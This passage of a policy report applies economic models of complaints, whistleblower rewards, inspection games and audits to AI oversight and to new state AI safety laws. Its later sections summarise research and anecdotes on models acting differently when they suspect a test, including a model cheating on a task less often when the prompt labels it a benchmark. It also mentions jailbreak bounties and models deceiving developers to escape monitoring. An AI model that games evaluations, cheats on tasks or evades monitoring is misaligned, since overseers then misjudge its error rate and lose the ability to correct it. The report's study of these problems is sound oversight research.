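| Less litigation | 10%, assumed | 44%, estimated |
| Examiners' pay and related costs | Included in the next row | $660 million more |
| Applicants' costs | $1.52 billion more | $301 million less |
| Saved on lawsuits | $262 million, including licensing | $491 million |
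| Saved on challenges before the patent office's own board | Not counted | $112 million |
| Net result | $1.26 billion loss | $244 million gain |

Their savings come to $904 million, or about $2,100 per application, compared with a cost of about $1,540 per application for the extra examination. Lawsuits come years after a patent, so these figures discount later savings by 3% a year. At a 7% discount rate, the savings would total about $803 million, still more than the cost.

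Whether the extra time is worth its cost depends more on lawyers' fees than on how many bad patents it would stop, although the two sides differ most visibly over the number of patents. If 44% of Lemley's litigation and licensing costs disappeared, the saving would be about $1.15 billion, less than the $1.52 billion that Lemley thought the extra time would cost. Without lower lawyers' fees for applicants, Frakes and Wasserman's savings would be $603 million, less than the $660 million cost. To break even, they need at least $57 million of the predicted $301 million fee saving.

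That saving comes from an estimate that examiners with more time would need 0.56 fewer rounds of argument with each applicant, whereas Lemley expected more argument. A review in Jotwell, a journal that discusses new legal scholarship, questions whether more time would mean fewer rounds and whether the office could hire enough good examiners. It also notes that the estimates extend the effects of promotion to the whole workforce. The evidence favours Frakes and Wasserman on the number of bad patents, but the net gain is less certain.

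Neither total includes the harm that an invalid patent does outside the legal system, such as higher prices or research that a rival abandons. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for closer examination. In later work on secondary drug patents, which cover inventions such as a new form of an existing drug, Frakes and Wasserman found that the benefits of closer examination greatly outweighed the costs once they counted lower drug prices. Patients who pay too much for a drug would struggle to challenge its patent, so the office has more reason to check such applications itself.

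Companies threatened with bad patents may not raise the alarm either. Lemley puts the median cost of a patent lawsuit up to the end of evidence-gathering at $799,000 for each side, so a company that receives a $50,000 demand will often pay it. If it fights and wins, its competitors no longer have to worry about the patent, though they contributed nothing. Companies can therefore stay quiet in the hope that another will fight, just as reviewers on a team can leave the checking to each other.

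A cheaper way to complain helps only if people want to use it. Congress created a procedure for outsiders to contest patents without going to court, but Lemley expected almost nobody to use it, because anyone who did gave up the right to contest the patent's validity in a later lawsuit. A 2011 law lets companies challenge patents before a board at the patent office, and Frakes and Wasserman's figures imply that each challenge costs about $450,000.

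The US patent office proposed new limits on these challenges in 2025. Four members of Congress supported the proposal, according to IPWatchdog's *Current and Former Lawmakers Lock Horns in Comments on USPTO's Proposed PTAB Changes* (2025), and said Congress never meant the board to become a tool "for harassment". Their worry is reasonable, but if the office relies on challengers to find its mistakes and makes challenges harder, it has more reason to examine applications carefully before granting patents.

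### When waiting makes sense

The patent debate suggests that overseers can rely on complaints only if four conditions hold: somebody sees the harm, that person has a reason to report it, the report reaches an overseer who acts on it, and the overseer can undo the damage.

These conditions fit into the checking threshold. Let a be the chance that a bad output leads to a complaint that the overseer acts on, and r the share of the loss that acting then removes. A bad output that slips through now costs L(1 − ar) on average instead of L, so inspecting is worthwhile only if the error rate is above

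c/(qL(1 − ar))

The first three conditions multiply together to give a. If each holds 80% of the time, only 51% of bad outputs lead to action.

Suppose 1 in 80 of the billing agent's invoices is wrong by $200, and the company cares equally about overcharges and undercharges. Reading an invoice costs $1 and catches 80% of errors. Without complaints, reading is worth the cost if more than 1 in 160 invoices is wrong, so the company should read them. Now suppose every error is an overcharge, 90% of the affected customers reach someone who fixes it, and a refund removes 95% of the harm. The average loss per error falls to $29 and the threshold rises to 1 in 23, so the company can leave the invoices unread.

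But customers who pay too little seldom complain. If half the errors are undercharges that nobody reports, the average loss is $114.50 and the threshold is about 1 in 92, so the company should start reading again. It may not realise this, because its complaint records contain only overcharges. If it adjusts the agent until complaints stop, the agent may end up undercharging everyone.

Two other AI errors fail the conditions more clearly.

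| | $200 overcharge on one invoice | Hidden flaw in critical software | 50-cent overcharge to a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone see it? | Usually the customer | Perhaps an attacker first | A few people |
| Do they have a reason to report it? | Yes | An attacker doesn't | Hardly |
| Will someone act? | Usually | If the operator takes reports from strangers | Staff may dismiss a 50-cent complaint |
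| Can the overseer undo it? | Yes, with a refund | Not after an attack | Yes, if they learn of it |

Suppose an AI agent leaves a flaw in the software that controls a power grid. The software works, so its users have nothing to complain about. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that a friendly researcher finds the flaw first and gets the operator to act, and that acting prevents 80% of the damage. The probability of a flaw at which checking becomes worthwhile then rises by only about a third. If a check costs $50 and catches 80% of flaws, and the possible loss is $10 million, that probability goes from 1 in 160,000 to about 1 in 122,000. The operator still has to do nearly all the checking that it would do if nobody ever reported anything.

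The 50-cent overcharge costs customers $500,000 in total. But complaining would take each customer ten minutes, which is worth about $5 to them, so it is rational for them to let it go, just as it is rational for Downs's voters to stay uninformed.

Some thinly spread harms are invisible even to victims who look for them. Suppose an AI system that screens job applications cuts older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 8%. Of every 1,000 older applicants, 20 lose an interview, but none of them can tell that they are among the 20. The pattern appears only in records covering all the applicants, so an overseer has to examine them, for example through an audit.

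Overseers can receive more alarms than they can act on. If a regulator receives 1,000 complaints, 20 of them serious, and can investigate only 50, choosing at random will turn up one serious complaint on average. Charging a fee would deter people with weak complaints, but it would also stop customers who lost only 50 cents from complaining at all. A better method is to group similar complaints, since fifty reports of the same small error may be more informative than one report of a large one.

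A complaint that comes too late to undo one error can still prevent the next. If the billing agent repeats a mistake on every invoice, the first customer to complain can spare thousands of others. Complaints therefore work best for small, frequent errors and badly for a single catastrophe, because there may be no second case to prevent.

### Do a few careful customers protect the rest?

People who never complain or inspect anything might still benefit from those who do. Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, argued that lawmakers should stop asking whether a typical buyer knows enough to choose well and ask whether the market is competitive. If enough buyers compare prices and contract terms, and sellers can't tell those buyers from the others, sellers have to treat everyone well to keep the careful ones.

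The share of careful buyers needed for a seller to offer a good warranty depends on what the warranty costs. Suppose a seller makes $50 on each sale before paying for the warranty. A share i of buyers read the contract and will go elsewhere if it lacks a good warranty, while the rest never read it. The seller earns more by offering the warranty if it costs less than i × $50 per buyer. If a third of buyers read the contract, the seller will spend up to about $16.67 per buyer on the warranty. If two in a thousand do, the seller will spend up to 10 cents.

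The share is a third in one of Schwartz and Wilde's numerical examples, and close to two in a thousand for software. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

In a 2009 version of the study, Bakos and colleagues also estimated that offering maintenance and support would cost a seller more than losing every informed buyer. They thought this would probably remain true even if buyers who read the terms were ten to a hundred times as common.

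The few readers were more likely to open a licence when reading it was more worthwhile, as with small companies and free software, where they had less of a reputation to rely on. But putting a licence in plain view did not get people to open it, so making sellers display their terms is unlikely to create a large informed minority. Bakos and colleagues accept that the terms may still be decent, because a seller may want to protect its reputation.

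In AI, the informed minority may be large business customers. A bank that tests a model before buying it could protect small customers who test nothing, as long as the developer sells them all the same model and they worry about the same failures. If the developer gives the bank a safer version, or the bank cares only about leaks of financial data, the bank's tests do little to protect a parent whose child uses the chatbot.

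Informed people can publicly raise an alarm as well as take their money elsewhere. When a shopper rejects a bad licence, the seller loses only one sale, so it takes many such shoppers to change the terms, but a single researcher who publishes a dangerous flaw in a model may force the developer to fix it for everyone. If two in every thousand users are informed, they are far too few to discipline a seller by leaving. For a popular AI product, though, they could be thousands of people, which is more than enough to raise an alarm.

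### Rewards for insiders

A company's employees often know the most about its failures. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who had first prompted the exposure, which was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not the employee Sherron Watkins.

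| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Regulators of the company's own industry and similar bodies | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets | 7% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes finding fraud, together revealed about as many cases as employees did. Dyck and colleagues explain this partly by how much effort it takes to get the information. Employees may come across a fraud in their ordinary work, whereas a regulator has to search many honest companies to find one.

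Employees who speak up can suffer for it. Of the employees named in the records, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. In 45% of cases the employee stayed anonymous. Many of those who spoke publicly said they wouldn't do it again. An insider may know everything and still have good reason to keep quiet, so the second condition can fail even when the first holds.

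Financial rewards seem to encourage people to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Such rewards are more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of those in other industries. The researchers still found a difference after allowing for other features of the industries, though healthcare workers may also find fraud easier to see. Employees who won False Claims Act cases received $46.7 million on average.

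Large rewards could also tempt people to invent complaints. In a 2007 version of the study, Dyck and colleagues reported that the rewards had affected detection without increasing frivolous suits. Rewards can also help deter fraud, according to research by Heemin Lee described in Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* Lee studied companies subject to state versions of the False Claims Act that let private citizens sue and share the proceeds.

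In the 2018 fiscal year, whistleblowers' suits recovered $2.1 billion for the US government, according to the Department of Justice, and the whistleblowers received $301 million, about 14% of it. Under a 2010 law, the SEC runs a similar programme that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. Money recovered is an imperfect measure of success, because it can rise when insiders report more or when companies cheat more. Dyck and colleagues studied only cases that came to light, so their study can't show how many stayed hidden.

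Legal protection without a reward did less in their data. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave whistleblowers new protection, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had any effect. The share of cases that auditors revealed rose from 6% to 24% in the same period, after new standards gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. The study covers only about two years after these changes, so it could have missed a slower effect of the protection. But the right to sue may not reassure an employee who expects to lose their career for reporting fraud.

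### Alarms for AI developers

Two state laws now apply these ideas to companies that build the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

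Lupia and McCubbins would call an incident report the agency's own account. The developer knows most about what happened and has most to lose by admitting it. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost business, and an unreported incident has a 50% chance of becoming public anyway. If it becomes public, the developer loses the $20 million and pays a $1 million fine. Staying silent then costs $10.5 million on average, which is less than the cost of reporting.

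The fine has little effect in this example. Reporting is cheaper than a cover-up only if exposure would cost the developer at least $19 million on top of the fine, for instance in lawsuits or lost trust, or if, with the fine alone, the chance of exposure is above 95%. Reporting rules therefore depend heavily on other people who could reveal what the developer hides.

Under SB 53, members of the public can report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Other employees who discover the same danger have to rely on more general employment law.

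The law doesn't pay whistleblowers, and a share of its fines would often be too little to persuade them to speak up. Suppose an engineer thinks speaking up has a 50% chance of setting their career back by $400,000, an expected cost of $200,000. If the authorities have a 50% chance of proving the case and the engineer would receive 30% of a $1 million fine, the expected reward is only $150,000. False Claims Act rewards are much larger because they depend on how much money the government recovers. An AI programme could instead pay a fixed amount, or fine developers in proportion to the danger they concealed.

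SB 53 also covers only the most serious events. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Wrong invoices fall far outside that definition, which is sensible because customers can report them. The 50-cent overcharge and the biased screening system also fall outside it, but their victims are unlikely to complain to anyone.

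SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An AI agent can do a lot of damage in 15 days, so reports under the longer deadline come too late to do much about the harm itself. They are mainly useful for warning the authorities about a failure that could happen again, perhaps at another company.

Bounties pay outsiders to find flaws before anyone gets hurt. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get a model past its safeguards on each of ten dangerous questions about biology. A programme like this suits hidden flaws, which affected users are unlikely to notice in time, because it gives skilled people a reason to search and a place to report what they find.

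Rarer flaws require larger prizes for finding them, just as rarer errors require larger rewards for reviewers. Suppose a search takes 100 hours, worth $5,000 to the person doing it. If the searcher has a 1 in 5 chance of winning, a $25,000 prize just covers that time on average. If better safeguards cut the chance to 1 in 50, the prize has to rise to $250,000. The developer will rarely have to pay it, but a prize that stays at $25,000 will attract fewer searchers as the model improves.

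A developer that receives no reports should therefore ask how hard people have looked. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a model with new safeguards, for prizes of up to $15,000, without finding a universal jailbreak. Those hours make the result more informative than a lack of reports alone. Even so, when Anthropic opened a later version to the public in February 2025, somebody found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

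## Random audits and independent auditors

So far, this report has mostly treated the error rate as something the overseer estimates. But people who know they might be inspected can choose how careful to be, so the best inspection rate depends on how they react to it.

### When the inspected party reacts

Suppose a company pays a contractor to translate its product manuals. The contractor uses AI and has promised that a person will check every page. Skipping the check saves the contractor $10 a page. The company can inspect the records for a page for $2, and an inspection reveals a skipped check 80% of the time. When that happens, the contractor has to do the check after all and pay a $90 penalty. A page that nobody checked costs the company $50 on average.

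If the company inspected every page, the contractor would never skip a check. The company would then find nothing and stop inspecting, so the contractor would start skipping checks again. Economists call this an inspection game. In its only equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone, both sides are unpredictable.

Let g be the contractor's gain from an unseen violation, F the loss if caught, and r the share of pages that the company inspects. With a catch rate of q, a violation brings the contractor an average of

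(1 − rq)g − rqF

This is zero when

r = g/(q(g + F))

In this example, the threshold inspection rate is $10/(0.8 × $100), or 12.5%. The contractor would always skip the check if the company inspected less often than this, and would never skip it if the company inspected more often.

The company is willing to inspect only some of the pages when an inspection is worth exactly what it costs. That happens when the share of unchecked pages equals the company's checking threshold, c/(qL), which here is $2/(0.8 × $50), or 5%. The formula is the same as before, but the violation rate now adjusts until it equals the threshold.

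So each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. Suppose the company raises the penalty to $190. That doubles g + F, the difference in the contractor's payoff between getting away with a violation and getting caught, so the inspection rate halves to 6.25%. The contractor still skips 5% of the checks, because the company's costs and losses haven't changed. Reducing violations requires changing the company's own payoffs. For example, if an inspection cost $1 instead of $2, the contractor would skip only 2.5% of the checks.

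In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), the political scientist George Tsebelis distinguishes decision problems, such as whether to stay at home because rain is likely, from games against a rational opponent, such as whether to speed when the police may be on patrol. He calls the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

Penalties can sometimes work. The result requires inspectors to notice that violations have become rarer and inspect less, but many inspectors have a fixed budget or quota.

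### Why a binding promise to inspect helps

Now suppose the company commits to inspecting a random 13% of pages, whatever it finds. The contractor would then lose 40 cents on average by skipping a check, so it checks every page. The company pays 26 cents a page for inspections, and no page goes unchecked.

| | Penalty | Pages inspected | Pages left unchecked | Average cost to the company per page |
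|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company decides as it goes | $90 | 12.5% | 5% | $2.50 |
| Company decides as it goes | $190 | 6.25% | 5% | $2.50 |
| Company is committed | $90 | 13% | None | $0.26 |
| Company is committed | $190 | 6.5% | None | $0.13 |

Raising the share of pages inspected by half a percentage point cuts the company's costs by about 90%. The higher penalty now helps too, because it lets the company deter the contractor with half as many inspections.

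The company's promise to inspect is hard to keep, because once the contractor checks every page, each inspection costs $2 and finds nothing. A manager who looks only at the next page will want to skip the inspection, and one who looks at last year's results may cancel the whole programme as a waste of money. If the contractor expects this, the promise has no effect. Something has to stop the company from changing its mind, such as a contract with a third party, a public lottery or a law.

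The expectation of an audit can deter misconduct, so an audit that finds nothing can still be well worth doing, though its results can't show whether it deterred anyone. This is a reason for the law to require audits that every overseer would rationally skip. A regulator that has seen five clean years may see little to gain from a sixth audit, even if those years were clean because everyone expected one, and a customer may reasonably prefer to let other customers pay for an audit.

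The inspections also have to be unpredictable when they cover only part of the work. If the company inspected every eighth page, the contractor would check only those pages.

Committing to inspections helps only with deliberate violations. If the contractor's staff check every page but miss some errors because the text is difficult, the prospect of an inspection may not make them more accurate. When mistakes are honest, the only benefits of an inspection are catching errors and learning from them, so the ordinary checking threshold applies.

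### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the threat of a government audit on local officials in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme funded the projects, and a typical grant was about $8,800. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of an audit, but officials in some randomly chosen areas learned before building started that an audit was certain.

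To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each road and estimated how much material it contained. They also surveyed local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken compared the estimated cost of the road with what the village said it had spent. Some sand and gravel is always lost during building, so the team built four short test roads to measure the normal loss.

The threat of a guaranteed audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, but almost 20% of spending was still missing in the villages that expected one.

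In the inspection game, guaranteed audits should stop all theft if auditors are good enough at finding it and the penalty is large enough. In these audits, most of the findings were about procedure and couldn't have proved a crime. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, although the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, which could shame those responsible. Because the audit rate was already 100%, only better detection or heavier penalties could have made the audits a stronger deterrent.

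Officials who expected an audit also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, perhaps because auditors would find this harder to object to than missing gravel.

During construction, the auditors audited one randomly chosen village in each area that expected audits, then wrote to all the villages there to say that they would be back. They did this because officials might otherwise have treated the announcement of audits as an idle threat.

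Olken also tried getting villagers to do the monitoring. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some also received anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending barely changed on average. The invitations reduced missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to watch, but not missing materials, and materials made up about three-quarters of spending. A thinner road harms each villager only a little, so each can leave the complaining to others.

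The two kinds of monitoring may also interfere with each other. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) builds on Olken's experiment and finds that inviting villagers to take part had a large effect where no audit was planned, but none where one was. This looks like the free-riding among reviewers. A company that announces an outside audit of its AI system should therefore expect some of its own staff to check less, and count that as a drawback of the audit.

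### Brazil's audit lottery

Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries, held together with the national lottery, to choose which municipalities to audit. The public draw makes the commitment to audit visible, so a mayor can't persuade the auditors to go elsewhere, and the auditors can't quietly stop coming after a few clean reports.

The chance of an audit in any one lottery was only 1.3%, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*. But the government held 40 lotteries in about twelve years. At that pace, a mayor would have around a 16% chance of being audited during a four-year term.

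Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) used the lottery as an experiment in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*. By February 2015, it had led to 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so some had been audited more than once. They compared auditors' findings in municipalities audited for the first time with findings in those that had been audited before. The lottery had determined at random which municipalities were in each group, and both groups faced the same risk of a new audit.

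Corruption was about 8% lower where there had been an earlier audit. An audit also raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20%.

If mayors had known the odds exactly, a past audit should have made little difference to how much they stole, because they would have learned nothing from it about the next one. Avis and colleagues suggest that mayors were unsure how likely audits were and learned from experience. In support of this, they found that corruption also fell by 7.5% when a neighbouring municipality was audited, in places where local media could spread the news. They also looked for signs that mayors had just learned to hide corruption better, and found none.

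Audits didn't reduce mismanagement, as distinct from corruption. We would expect this if audits mainly deter deliberate rule-breaking and do less to prevent mistakes.

Avis and colleagues also used a model of the mayors' choices to simulate other policies. A 10% increase in the legal cost of corruption would lower corruption by about 9.8%. Raising the chance of an audit by 10% would lower it by 14.6% among mayors in their first term and 9.3% among those in their second. In Tsebelis's game, a heavier penalty wouldn't reduce violations because the inspector can respond by inspecting less. The mayors were chosen for audit by lottery, so the chance of an audit wouldn't fall when penalties rose.

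In a separate experiment in May 2009, the government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. Avis and colleagues report that this reduced the share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption by about 20%.

The Brazilian programme also limits auditors to projects chosen by lottery, unless headquarters permits them to look at something else. They work in teams of 10 to 15, earn high salaries and send their reports to a central office, which publishes them. These arrangements make it harder for a mayor to bribe an auditor and for an auditor to go easy on a friend.

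### When looking makes things worse

An overseer can sometimes do better by not looking, even when looking takes no effort or money, because people's behavior can change for the worse when they know the overseer will have the information. This differs from rational ignorance in the usual sense, where the information isn't worth the effort or money needed to get it.

The economist Jacques Crémer analysed one such case in *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995). Suppose a company tells the supplier of its AI agent that it will end the contract after any serious outage. The contract is worth $100,000 to the supplier. Outages happen 5% of the time if the supplier is careful and 15% of the time if it isn't. Care raises the chance of keeping the contract by ten percentage points, which is worth $10,000, so the supplier will be careful if care costs it $8,000.

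Suppose the company gets to know the supplier well and learns that its engineers are better than anyone it could hire instead. After an outage, the company will want to keep them. The supplier knows this, so the threat to replace it no longer works, and care is no longer worth $8,000 to it. If the company had kept its distance and known only about the outage, it would have taken the outage as a bad sign and looked for another supplier, which would have made its threat believable.

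This argument depends on what the company would learn by looking. In the example, it learns how able the supplier is. If it could instead learn whether the supplier had been careful, it could end the contract only for carelessness, and looking would help. An inspection of safety records is usually meant to show whether the supplier has been careful.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described another cost of scrutiny in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). A boss who knows enough about a decision will overrule the employee who made it. An employee who expects this has less reason to look for good ideas, so the boss may want to stay too busy to interfere.

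A simplified numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a manager's favourite way of testing an AI agent is worth 100 points to the company, and a good idea from an engineer is worth 90. If the manager never studies the question, the engineer works hard and always finds a good idea, so the company gets 90. If the manager is informed half the time, the engineer works half as hard and finds an idea only half the time. The company then gets an average of 50 points from the manager's choices and 22.5 from the engineer's, or 72.5 in total. The manager would have to be informed about 89% of the time for the company to do better than if the manager never looked, even without counting the manager's time.

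Regulators could have this effect on a developer's safety staff if they rewrote every test plan the staff proposed. An auditor who only checks whether the developer did what it promised is less likely to do so. Both arguments concern people who weigh effort against reward, so they give no reason to leave an AI system's output unread.

### Do models behave differently when they expect a test?

Companies that build or deploy AI have money and reputations to lose, so the inspection game can apply to them much as it does to a contractor. A model can't pay a fine, but *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to AI as well, using "incentive" only to mean that training makes some behaviour more likely. The paper doesn't assume that a model thinks about rewards.

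Agarwal and colleagues trained one model to solve programming problems and another to check its answers. In their theory, stronger penalties for wrong answers discourage the solver from giving them, but also give the checker less reason to check, as in Tsebelis's game. The two models may also never reach an equilibrium, since each keeps adjusting to the other. So the researchers used a third program to keep changing the rewards during training. This reduced confident wrong answers by as much as 52% on programming tests. The experiment used a small model and shows only what happens during training, not that the risk of being caught deters a finished model.

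A finished model could still act differently when something suggests that it is being tested. Overseers would then get a wrong estimate of its error rate from the test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. In 96% of runs of one test, a model considered the possibility that it was being evaluated. A model can do this without changing its behaviour, so the figure doesn't measure how often tests mislead. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties overseers rely on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers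 monitoring useful.

In a small experiment, the blogger peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, and covers one artificial task. An overseer with a checking threshold of 20% who saw only the labelled test would have wrongly stopped reading Fable 5.2's work on such tasks.

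Models don't always behave better in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made a large difference, and a wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct description. So, unlike the Brazilian mayors, the models seem to respond more to what they think the task is than to being watched. A test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

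Overseers can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. Each had an internal signal that separated test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance, although part of the signal may have reflected differences in subject and style. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that the model knew it was in a test. Recognition also appears to be spreading. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

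A random sample of real work avoids much of this problem. If the overseer draws the sample after the agent has finished, the model can't work out from the task which jobs will be inspected. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random sampling partly for this reason, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they predict scrutiny. Such an audit mainly deters a company from misconduct, but for a finished model it mainly gives the overseer an unbiased estimate of the error rate. It comes too late to prevent irreversible actions, so those still need a check beforehand.

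### Auditors that the audited company pays

Everything so far assumes that the auditor reports what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system on 473 factories over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a randomly chosen half of the factories, they changed several things together:

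- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians went back to some of the factories, also chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

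The old audits had hardly threatened anyone because, in terms of the inspection game, the inspection rate was high but the catch rate was close to zero. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed to the improvement. Random assignment without back-checks, for example, might have freed auditors from needing to please the factory without giving them a reason to work hard.

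Illinois will soon rely on auditors in a similar position. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. Starting in 2028, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have an outside auditor examine each year whether they have complied with the law and how good their internal controls are.

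The version that the state Senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains detailed rules for auditors:

| | Gujarat before | Gujarat's reform | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | The developer |
| Can pay depend on the result? | No formal rule needed, since the factory could hire someone else | Only on accuracy | No |
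| Does anyone repeat the work? | Rarely | Yes, for a random sample | The audit rules don't require it |
| Who sees the report? | The regulator | The regulator | The public and the state, with redactions |

Illinois does more than Gujarat's old system to keep auditors independent. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. The developer must show the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, but can forbid the auditor to copy or remove them. The report must describe the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law.

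These rules don't deal with the incentive that Gujarat's reform removed. Suppose an auditor earns $300,000 a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the client for five years. If a critical report has a 50% chance of ending the relationship, it costs the auditor $750,000 on average, even though no payment formally depends on the result. If the state repeated one audit in ten and always caught a false report, the auditor would have to lose at least $6.75 million each time it was caught for honesty to pay. An auditor with many clients might lose that much by being banned from the work. But the law covers only a few large companies, so an auditor may depend heavily on one client and have little other AI business to lose.

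Back-checks would also be harder than in Gujarat, where a technician could measure the smoke again. Two competent, honest auditors might disagree about whether a developer's internal controls are adequate. A state could still recheck the factual parts, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described, or plant a known error in the records, as employers do, to see whether the auditor finds it. Random assignment would need a pool of qualified auditors, which may be small for now.

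The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy of the auditor's report. The developer must keep one for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, so investigators might obtain it later. But a regulator who can't see what the auditor found will struggle to judge whether the audit was careful.

The penalties may also be too small. Latham & Watkins' briefing, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Suppose a developer saves $20 million by skipping a safety step it had promised to take. If getting caught means it must take the step and pay $3 million, even a guaranteed audit deters it only if the auditor has at least an 87% chance of discovering the omission. If it has already released the model and can keep the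 $20 million, the fine alone won't deter it, however often it is audited. Deterrence would then have to come from lost customers, lawsuits and embarrassment, which is a good reason to publish the findings.

Developers can also invite outside reviewers voluntarily. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce announced that its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's own tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions the two organisations negotiated. People working on site may find things that an auditor reading documents would miss. However, the assessment is voluntary, so OpenAI can decline the next one and other developers have no reason to expect the same scrutiny. A law requiring annual audits gives them that reason, provided that auditors can report what they find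 without serious consequences for themselves.
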